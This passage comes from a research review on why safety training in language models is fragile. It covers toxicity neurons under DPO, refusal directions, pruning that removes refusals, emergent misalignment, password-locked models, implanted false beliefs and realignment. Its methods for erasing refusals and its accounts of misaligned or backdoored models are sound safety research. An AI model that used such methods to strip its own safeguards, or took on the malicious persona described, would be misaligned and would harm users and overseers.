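Yang and colleagues then patched all the neurons in the four groups at once. This reproduced 121% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 117% in Mistral, 94% in Gemma and 85% in Llama. They conclude that the four groups together replicate DPO's effect. But they had included only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO and left out those whose contribution rose, so the large effect is partly a result of how they chose the neurons.

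A rough calculation shows how strong this selection can be. If the contributions of Llama's 459,000 neurons had changed purely at random, with a typical change of size s, most of the changes would cancel, and the total change would usually be within a few multiples of 680s. But the neurons whose contributions fell would together account for a drop of about 183,000s. The real changes may also be close to random. The size of a neuron's activation shift had almost no correlation with its alignment to the probe (at most 0.004), and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random.

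As a check, they patched only the neurons whose contributions had risen, and toxicity increased in every model, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2. This confirms that the contributions affect behaviour, but the effects of the two patches do not add up to the effect of DPO. In GPT-2, one patch lowers the score by 0.406 and the other raises it by 0.308, a net fall of about 0.10, whereas DPO lowers it by 0.335. The neurons must interact, or part of DPO's effect must come from the attention layers. Patching every feed-forward neuron at once would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report that experiment.

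Another of their experiments avoids the selection problem. In the original models, they chose neurons only by their alignment with the probe and the sign of their activation, without using anything learned from DPO. Changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that lowers toxicity, reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, with a small loss of text quality. Small changes spread across a network can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, although this doesn't prove that DPO works that way.

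The evidence against the toxic-neuron explanation is stronger than the evidence for the four groups, because Yang and colleagues chose the 256 neurons by their value vectors, not by how DPO had changed them. The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 (strong curses, mild insults and sexual terms), about 75% of value vectors were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

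### Signs of a compact mechanism

Refusals, by contrast, seem to depend on a small share of a model's weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for weights in two Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total in the 7-billion-parameter model, raised the unsafe-answer rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, down from 58%. The paper calls these weights "safety-critical neurons", but each one is a single number in a weight matrix rather than a whole neuron.

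3% of a model this size is about 200 million weights, so the set is small only as a proportion. It also leaves out every weight that ranked high for ordinary tasks. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals without excluding those weights, general accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusals therefore depend heavily on weights the model also needs for other work, and the 3% is only the part that can be separated from that work.

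Their results also show why probes are a poor guide to where refusal behaviour is located. In the 7-billion-parameter model, probes on more than half of the attention heads could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads weakened refusals less than removing the selected weights did, when both reduced general accuracy by the same amount.

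Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found an even more compact pattern, this time in activations. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including larger models than most of this literature covers. In each model, they subtracted the average residual stream for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The direction of the resulting vector controlled refusals. Erasing that direction from the stream made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

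Later work suggests that refusal occupies few dimensions, but probably more than one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. According to the review of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing.

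Some evidence also points to a small set of important neurons. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied why training on mathematical reasoning can make models more willing to answer harmful requests. They paired each harmful request with a reworded version that the model was sure to refuse, and selected the neurons most active in the refusals. Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.26% on average, whereas zeroing randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 2.19%.

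Zeroing the safety neurons also reduced accuracy in mathematics by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for random neurons, so the neurons aren't reserved for safety. Yan and colleagues measured the overlap by combining how much the neurons' activations shrank on safety prompts during mathematical training with how much they grew on mathematics. Across four models, this measure had an average correlation of 0.65 with the loss of safety, against 0.06 for random neurons. The correlation varied from 0.30 to 0.89 between models, and each was calculated from only eight checkpoints of a single training run. The measure and the loss of safety could also correlate because both drift during training, without one causing the other.

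### Freezing weights and filtering updates

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing important weights protects refusals. They ranked the weights of the 7-billion-parameter chat model by importance for safety, froze the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse after this fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
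|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when the fine-tuning was very short and a large part of the model was frozen. With 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the weights lowered the rate by just five percentage points. Wei and colleagues suggest that later training creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

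A simpler possibility is that the frozen weights receive different inputs, because weights in earlier layers can still change. DPO made GPT-2's toxic neurons less active by changing their inputs, and later training could do the same to neurons that support refusals. If so, freezing a few neurons could fail to preserve refusals even if refusals depended only on those neurons.

Another way to protect a behaviour is to remove from each later update any part that lies in directions important for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such directions exist in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They found the directions in which each pretrained model's weights differed most from those of its safety-trained version. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on new data and kept either only the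 part of each update that lay in those directions or only the part outside them.

The top directions accounted for more than their share of both useful and harmful behaviour. In one test, the new data were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. The full update raised a small Qwen model's mathematics score from 0.47 to 0.60 and its harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.55 to 2.16. Keeping only the top half of the directions gave scores of 0.55 and 1.80, while keeping the same number of random directions gave 0.52 and 1.68. Removing the top directions reduced harm but also reduced mathematical skill. The pattern held in individual layers and in a model made safe with DPO alone.

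Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the directions that dominate the activations for mathematics prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts. The mathematics directions overlapped with the harmful ones well above chance, sometimes more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. They conclude that safety isn't linearly separable in activations either, which seems to contradict the finding of a single refusal direction.

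But two sets of activations can share their dominant directions and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless prompts produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate accounts for 99% of the squared length in both sets, so their dominant directions are identical, but the second coordinate separates the sets perfectly. So the overlap doesn't rule out a refusal direction. The results on weights are more relevant to fragility, because they suggest that a developer can't protect safety by blocking weight changes in a few directions without also blocking useful learning.

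### Are single neurons meaningful units?

Asking whether a few neurons hold a behaviour assumes that neurons are a sensible unit to count. For years many researchers doubted this because of superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Several studies in 2026 challenged that view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler features.

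*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the essay as a working hypothesis. An audit of Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of neurons had one main function and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026).

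In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but adds the name "John" for both.

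A neuron with a clear function can still be one of thousands that produce a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. They describe facts as distributed but readable. DPO's effect could be similar, with each neuron in the four groups having an obvious role but no small subset accounting for the result.

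The number of neurons in use also seems to grow with the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present neurons as sparse and predictable units of computation in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that their sparsity figures come from one model and reports a similar test on 23 open models. The test measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A behaviour that needs a fixed share of the active neurons would therefore involve more of them in a larger model.

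*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) has the most relevant result for fine-tuning. It compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models trained to have backdoors, emergent misalignment and other hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning had reused functions that the neurons already had from pretraining, and inspecting neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This agrees with the evidence that fine-tuning builds on existing abilities. It also suggests that researchers can identify some of the neurons behind a narrow behaviour, though the behaviour may also depend on other neurons.

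### How many small changes produce one direction

The evidence for a single refusal direction is compatible with the evidence for widespread changes, because the first concerns activations and the second concerns weights. A training step can shift the value vectors of thousands of neurons along a single direction d, as with the offset in GPT-2. Those shifts then move the layer's output only along d, whatever activations a later input produces.

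Suppose 10,000 neurons each have activation 0.1, and training shifts each neuron's value vector by 0.001 along a direction d. Together they move the residual stream by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 1 along d. A single neuron with activation 1 whose value vector shifts by 1 along d would move the stream by the same amount. Later layers receive the same vector in both cases, so erasing d from the stream would have the same effect. Patching the stream after the final layer, as in the study of the last layers, can't distinguish the two cases either, because it copies only the total.

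An experimenter could distinguish them by returning the neurons of a fine-tuned model to their original weights a few at a time, starting with those that seem to contribute most, and measuring how much of the old behaviour comes back. Restoring 100 neurons would undo 1% of the shift in the example with 10,000 neurons, while restoring just one would undo all of it in the other example. The neurons should be ranked using different prompts from those in the test, so that selection doesn't inflate the result as it did with the four groups. Restoring neurons in a random order would provide a baseline. Copying the fine-tuned weights into the original model in the ranked order would test whether those changes are sufficient to produce the new behaviour.

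The experiment has to restore weights rather than patch activations, because patching shows which neurons the effect passes through, and those may not be the neurons that training changed, as with the toxic neurons in GPT-2. Hong and colleagues came close to this test in their unlearning study. They restored the original value vectors five layers at a time and recovered almost none of the suppressed knowledge. This is evidence against the change being confined to the value vectors in any five neighbouring layers, but the change could still have been in the key vectors or the attention layers, so a full test would need to restore those too.

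If a few neurons turned out to carry a behaviour, a developer would still need to know whether freezing them protects it. A better version of Wei and colleagues' freezing test would also penalise changes to the frozen neurons' inputs during later training.

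## Does narrow training data cause the fragility?

Most of the behaviours that later training removed had been learned from uniform data, from few examples, at the end of the model's original training, and through only slight changes to the weights. Any of these four factors could make a behaviour fragile, and each calls for a different remedy: more varied examples, more examples, earlier training or a larger change to the weights. Uniform data can't be the only cause, because harmless fine-tuning also weakened Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals, which the model had learned through a long programme of safety training.

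In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) discuss models that safety researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a false belief or a hidden goal, in order to study it. They argue that narrow training may make these models misleading, because it leaves behaviour elsewhere unspecified and makes the trained concept too prominent. They also suspect that the trained behaviour is fragile, meaning that it is not robust to changes of context and generalises poorly to related tasks. They mention poor resistance to later training only in passing, as a weakness that narrow data might also explain in commercial models.

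### Behaviour the data leave unspecified

A fine-tuning loss has no term for prompts outside the training data, so training on code alone can change how a model talks about history or medicine. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, which, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 by fine-tuning a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

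Uniform data alone did not cause broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found none after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. Those datasets were about as narrow as the one that did cause misalignment, so the content of the examples must matter. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version does become misaligned when a prompt contains cues from its training, which makes the second control weaker evidence than it first seemed.

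In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and two colleagues, including Neel Nanda, built a simplified case for study by applying rank-1 LoRA to just nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In related work, the same four researchers tried to train a 48-layer model, probably also Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise.

Training the model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned in general was surprisingly difficult. When the researchers mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, the model became misaligned in general once the bad advice made up a sixth of the data. With less bad advice than that, it learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the general one properly. They succeeded only by having GPT-4o write a parallel version of each medical example on another subject, such as finance,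 and penalising KL divergence from the original chat model on these versions during training.

| Training data | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

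The researchers then compared the narrow solution, trained with the penalty, and the general one, trained without it. They tested three kinds of change at layer 24: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. To compare efficiency, they multiplied each trained change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data. Even with both solutions at their best scale, the general one reached a lower loss, and it usually did so with a smaller change.

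To compare the stability of the two solutions, they replaced the trained parameters x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this gives 0.8x + 0.6y. The narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's at every noise level. They also removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. Both the vector and the LoRA versions moved to the general solution, and the model became broadly misaligned.

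A weak penalty could also give a false impression of success. Some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at first, but gave them once the researchers scaled up the trained change. These models had learned general misalignment, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show.

One possible reason for the general solution's lower loss is that a narrow solution needs a condition, such as "if the question is medical", and even rare failures of that condition add a lot to the loss. Suppose the general solution always gives the bad answer's next token a probability of 0.7, for a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The narrow solution gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases, but misses the medical context in the rest and gives it 0.001. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.45, which is higher than the general solution's even though it does better in most cases. However, a language model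 should seldom fail to recognise a medical question, so the set-up may be part of the reason instead. A single added vector is the same for every input, so it can't contain a condition, and later layers have to supply one. The rank-32 LoRA is more flexible but still changes only one layer.

These results complicate the idea that narrow data produce fragile behaviour. Training on the narrow dataset led to the more stable of the two solutions, and the less stable one was confined to a narrow set of prompts. Refusals are also confined to a narrow set of prompts, so they may be fragile for the same reason. But the experiment tested stability against random noise and further training on the same bad advice, not against training on unrelated data.

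In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions by changing only the learning-rate schedule. None of the 29 schedules they report for one model and one kind of data combined better general behaviour with an equal or lower training loss. The preference for the general solution therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular schedule.

Mixing other data into the training can make misalignment harder to see without removing it. In *ContextLift* (2026), 34–38% of answers were misaligned after narrow training alone, and mixing in generic safety data cut this to 1.9–5.6%. But a single sentence that mentioned the training domain raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Including the same safety examples twice barely changed the rates, so more data without more variety didn't help. *When Does Interleaving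 Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement between studies of mixing to the length of the test prompts.

### Has narrow training worn away earlier training?

Giordani argues that a chat model keeps the unaligned tendencies of its pretrained version, and that emergent misalignment appears when training on insecure code erodes the instruction tuning that suppressed them. If so, the fragile behaviour is the alignment that instruction tuning produced.

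Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and one fine-tuned further on insecure code. He measured the probability each assigned to a harmful answer in which the assistant wishes to kill people who threaten it. The pretrained and insecure-code models gave this answer similar probabilities, both much higher than the instruction-tuned model's. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model strongly favoured "help", while the other two spread their probability over more words, including "control" and "erase".

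Giordani also defined an "alignment direction" at each layer as the average difference between the instruction-tuned and pretrained models' activations on insecure code. Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the instruction-tuned one in early layers and moved towards the pretrained one in deeper layers. Erosion predicts this pattern, but so do other explanations, because the measurement ignores every other direction. For example, if the pretrained model is at (0, 0), the instruction-tuned one at (1, 0) and the misaligned one at (0.3, 2), the misaligned model has lost 70% of its alignment by this measure but is still far from the pretrained model.

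Another test compared gradients from two datasets that had the same insecure code as answers but differed in their requests, with one asking for the code for teaching. Gradients within each dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. Giordani infers that insecure code pushes the model away from its alignment. However, the test centred the gradients by subtracting their mean, which can create opposition by itself. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The test therefore shows that the two datasets have different effects, but not that they push the weights in opposite directions. Giordani does not present it as definitive proof of erosion.

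One of the main directions in which instruction tuning had changed the activations on insecure code closely matched the main direction for toxic answers. This finding is the most useful for explaining why the effect is so broad, because weakening that direction through training on code could also affect conversation. It is compatible with the work on general solutions, since the easiest general solution to learn might reverse part of the instruction tuning.

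Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model in a chat format would help to show how much erosion explains. If the pretrained model gives misaligned answers less often, training must have added something. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.

Some of the apparent fragility of emergent misalignment comes from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could still cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Examples in a uniform dataset are especially likely to share such a feature, and a change in that feature can look like a change in values.

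### Concepts that become too prominent

Cloud and Slocum's second concern came from Slocum's experience implanting false facts in models. The facts sometimes came up in conversations only loosely related to them. The plan was to test auditing methods on the models, but the facts were so prominent that the test was too easy. Two colleagues applied the logit lens and found traces of the false fact in the activations before anyone had asked about it. Training on a mix of the synthetic documents and generic text solved much of the problem. The new models still treated the fact as true, but it seemed less prominent.

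The colleagues' informal analysis later became a full study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025), according to a footnote in *Narrow finetuning is different*. The researchers took 33 narrowly trained models with one to 32 billion parameters, ran each one and its original version on random web text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the activations made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these clues worked out the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, even with ten times as many questions. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

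Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every example concerns cake, always representing cake lowers the model's training loss and never raises it. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace direction with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. The loss on ordinary text fell in two, and in the third it rose about as much as it did when they replaced activations along random directions.

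This suggests how uniform data could make a behaviour fragile. If a constant shift raises the loss on ordinary text, the gradients from later training on ordinary text will oppose it and tend to remove it. Removing the shift would also remove any behaviour that depends on it. The shift resembles the nearly constant offset that DPO produced in GPT-2. Minder and colleagues did not train their models further, so nobody has tested this prediction.

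One experiment separated the effect of uniformity from the effect of the amount of narrow data by keeping 40,000 synthetic documents and adding different amounts of ordinary text. Even 4,000 ordinary documents substantially weakened the traces of fine-tuning. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline level, but the model's belief in the false facts also weakened. Belief weakened much less in the other two models.

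### How much fragility comes from fine-tuning late?

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which is on Cloud and Slocum's list of possibly misleading experiments, contains a test of their suspicion. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it.

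To see whether the lock was weak because it came from fine-tuning, they trained small transformers with 18 million parameters to apply simple functions to a row of digits. Without the password, the models had to leave out 16 of the 32 functions. Some models learned the lock from the start, while others first learned to apply all the functions and were then fine-tuned to add the lock. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Fine-tuned locks trained on more data were also harder to undo.

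Both groups learned from the same kind of locked and unlocked examples, so the uniformity of the data can't explain the difference between them. Unlike the other group, the fine-tuned models had first learned the opposite behaviour, and they probably retained the ability to produce it. They may also have seen fewer locked examples. The experiment therefore suggests that the difference comes from the order of training, and perhaps also from the amount of data.

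In a comment on Cloud and Slocum's essay, one of the researchers behind the password study guessed that the study's main results understate the number of examples needed by a factor of two to ten, and by no more than a factor of 100. The researcher had limited confidence in this range because the toy task was so simple. Even a factor of ten would turn one example into only ten, so the qualitative result would still hold.

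Another commenter objected that every known training method except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that commercial models have the same problems. Someone replied that this might be true but was a matter of degree, since researchers' fine-tuning is even narrower than that of AI companies. The evidence supports the reply about how prominent the traces of training are, because broad chat training left faint ones. But it supports the objection about fragility, because harmless data easily weakened commercial safety training.

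### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Narrowly trained beliefs can be quite robust if the training documents are varied enough. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model than most in this literature. Some described plausible recent events, while others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. The researchers compared three methods: putting the fact into a persuasive system prompt, editing selected weights directly, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

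The researchers tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it maintained the fact when challenged, and whether probes classified the fact as true. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F, for example, might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompting and training on synthetic documents worked well on such tasks, but weight editing did not. However, models often abandoned prompted beliefs when a second model argued against them over four turns. Most beliefs from synthetic documents survived, except some that contradicted basic knowledge.

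Ordinary truth probes classified false facts as largely true, whether they came from prompts or synthetic documents. A stricter test searched for any linear direction that could separate the false facts from true ones. It found one for all but the most plausible facts implanted through synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model may still believe a fact that can be separated this way, because the probe might be detecting a quirk of the training text.

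Their additional experiments come closer than most to separating the variety of training data from its quantity. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document paraphrased the same description. More variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirectly related reasoning.

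They also used fewer distinct documents while holding the number of training steps fixed. For plausible facts, a much smaller set worked about as well. For one implausible fact, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. The rank of the weight change mattered less than one might expect. A rank-1 LoRA implanted facts poorly after one pass through the documents but successfully after ten, so a simple change can implant a robust belief if training lasts long enough. A low-rank change can still be large, however, and ten passes may also have made this one larger.

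This study's definition of depth does not include resistance to later training. Arguing with a model does not change its weights, so a belief that withstands argument can still disappear after a few gradient steps. More varied data did slow the later loss of refusals in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but their datasets also differed in other ways.

### Moving the data into pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, directly measured resistance to later training. They pretrained language models with 135 million parameters on web text, trained them on a smaller target dataset, and then fine-tuned them on different data. In the most controlled experiments, the target data were about music and the later data were about chemistry. They measured how much the model's loss on music rose after fine-tuning on chemistry.

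In one experiment, researchers varied how much of the music data they included in pretraining, from none to all of it, and then trained every model on music until it stopped improving. The models were then about equally good at music, but after further training on chemistry, those that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less. Performance straight after training therefore doesn't show how durable an ability is.

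Those models had also trained on more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the test with exactly one pass through the music data for every model. They moved a share of it into pretraining and kept the rest for the later stage. A larger share in pretraining gave worse results on music at first but better results after the chemistry training. The total amount of music data can't explain this difference, because it was the same for every model.

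Feng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a two-layer linear network. In the simplest case, an ability has strength θ = w₁w₂, and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. If both weights are zero after pretraining, both gradients are also zero, so later training can't build the ability. It can lower the loss only by changing features that other tasks share, and further fine-tuning then overwrites those changes. A little early exposure gives the ability its own features, which later data do not activate and so do not change. Real networks are not linear and rarely start at exactly zero, so this illustrates a possible mechanism.

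The fixed-budget experiment still changes two things at once, because music data in pretraining come earlier and are also mixed with web text, whereas the later stage contains only music. Another experiment changed only the mixture. Making general text 1% of the later stage further improved the balance between keeping the music ability and learning chemistry. This agrees with the Pythia-70M result, where mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning made a behaviour more durable. In Feng and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models, early exposure still helped, but mixing in general text had a weaker effect.

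Of the four factors, the amount of data has the clearest evidence against it as a full explanation. Timing and uniformity both seem to matter, though no experiment has fully separated them. The role of the size of the weight change is the least certain, because the other three factors all affect it. Feng and colleagues used between 30 million and 300 million tokens of music, which is very different from a few hundred refusals.

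### Varying the four factors separately

A better experiment would train a model to refuse harmful requests and vary each factor while keeping the others as constant as possible.

| Factor | Settings to compare | Hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | One refusal wording or many | Requests, number of examples, answer length |
| Amount | 200 or 10,000 different requests | Range of wordings, training steps |
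| Timing | Refusals spread through pretraining or added in a final stage | Number of refusals, their proportion in each batch, total general text |
| Weight change | Strong or weak penalty on distance from the starting weights | Data and their order |

Keeping the proportion of narrow data in each batch constant separates the effect of timing from the effect of mixing. If refusals make up 5% of some batches early in pretraining, they should also make up 5% of the batches in the final stage, with general text filling the rest. A further comparison could remove the general text from the final stage to measure the effect of mixing alone.

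Two settings for each factor give 16 combinations, and each needs several random seeds. Before the removal stage, every model should refuse equally often and give its refusals similar probabilities, because a behaviour that starts stronger will last longer. Matching the models this way may require different training lengths, in which case the experiment also needs a control for the number of initial training steps. All the models would then train on the same harmless dataset, which none of them had seen. The main measure would be the number of steps in this stage until the refusal rate falls by half. The experiment also needs to count refusals of harmless requests.

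The design gives eight pairs of models that differ only in whether their refusals all use the same wording. If uniform data causes the fragility, the model with one wording should lose its refusals sooner in most pairs. If it loses them sooner only when the refusals were trained in the final stage, the cause is the combination of uniform data and late training.

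## Is an overwritten behaviour gone, and why do some resist removal?

When a model stops refusing, its weights may still hold traces of the training that taught it to refuse. There is better evidence for a different claim, that pretrained abilities survive beneath a fine-tuned behaviour, as the skill of counting a's did in the toy models. But this is only weak evidence that a fine-tuned behaviour survives after later training overwrites it, because pretraining uses vastly more data and the fine-tuned behaviour may have been only a slight change to the model.

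### Training on random answers

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to make Llama 2 7B forget 21 tasks, each posed as a choice between two answers. They first trained the model on correct answers, then on the same questions with answers chosen at random. A model that has lost the skill should score 50% on new questions. Their forget ratio is

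(F − R) / (F − 50%),

where F is the accuracy after training on correct answers and R the accuracy after training on random ones. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, for example, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75.

Forgetting varied greatly between tasks. The model largely forgot how to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On physical common sense and science questions, it learned to give near-random answers to the training questions but still answered new ones correctly, even when they were very similar to the training questions. Using 100 examples instead of 1,000 made little difference. Training on wrong answers instead of random ones preserved the same abilities, and two other models, GPT-J-6B and GPT-2, showed broadly the same pattern.

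Forgetting depended more on the test task than on the training task. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately but began to guess on sentence entailment. Task difficulty did not predict forgetting. The model tended to forget more when its initial confidence in the correct answers was low or when its internal representations of the questions varied little, but both were weak predictors.

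Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes on a late layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probes did about as well after the random training as before it, even on tasks where the model's answers were now no better than chance. The information was therefore still in the activations, whether or not the model could use it.

The probes can't show whether the earlier fine-tuning survived, because they scored about as well on the pretrained model. The model's own answers are more informative. On some tasks, they were less accurate after the random training than after the correct training, but still more accurate than the pretrained model's, so part of what fine-tuning had added survived the attempt to remove it.

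### Realigning a misaligned model

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because a little good data seems to erase it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the share to 0.5%.

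To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the pretrained GPT-4o's activations, which gave them 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad data, then steered the model along each one. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

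Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So the malicious character seems to come from pretraining, and training on bad data makes it more active.

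If a realigned GPT-4o became malicious again, it might be drawing on a character that every copy of GPT-4o contains, including copies never trained on insecure code. Showing that the overwritten fine-tuning survived therefore requires finding something in the realigned model that the original GPT-4o lacks.

Wang and colleagues found that, on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps of realignment. The model realigned with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one realigned with secure code. The researchers suggest that data from another domain mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while data from the same domain do more to reverse the original training. In the model realigned with health advice, the toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level.

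That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was also clearly more active than in the original model, yet the models gave no misaligned answers on the main test. So a model can behave well even when the feature is more active than usual, and nobody has shown that the activity that remains after realignment makes a relapse easier.

A feature's return to its original level would not prove the behaviour is gone either, since the trait could have moved elsewhere in the model. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), two earlier methods tried to prevent misalignment by penalising, during training, the directions associated with it. Both failed, at least one of them because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

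### What quick relearning proves

Researchers often test whether an overwritten behaviour is still there by retraining the model on it, and they take fast recovery as a sign that it is. This test needs a control model that never had the behaviour and starts from the same score, because a capable model learns many simple behaviours quickly, including ones it has never had.

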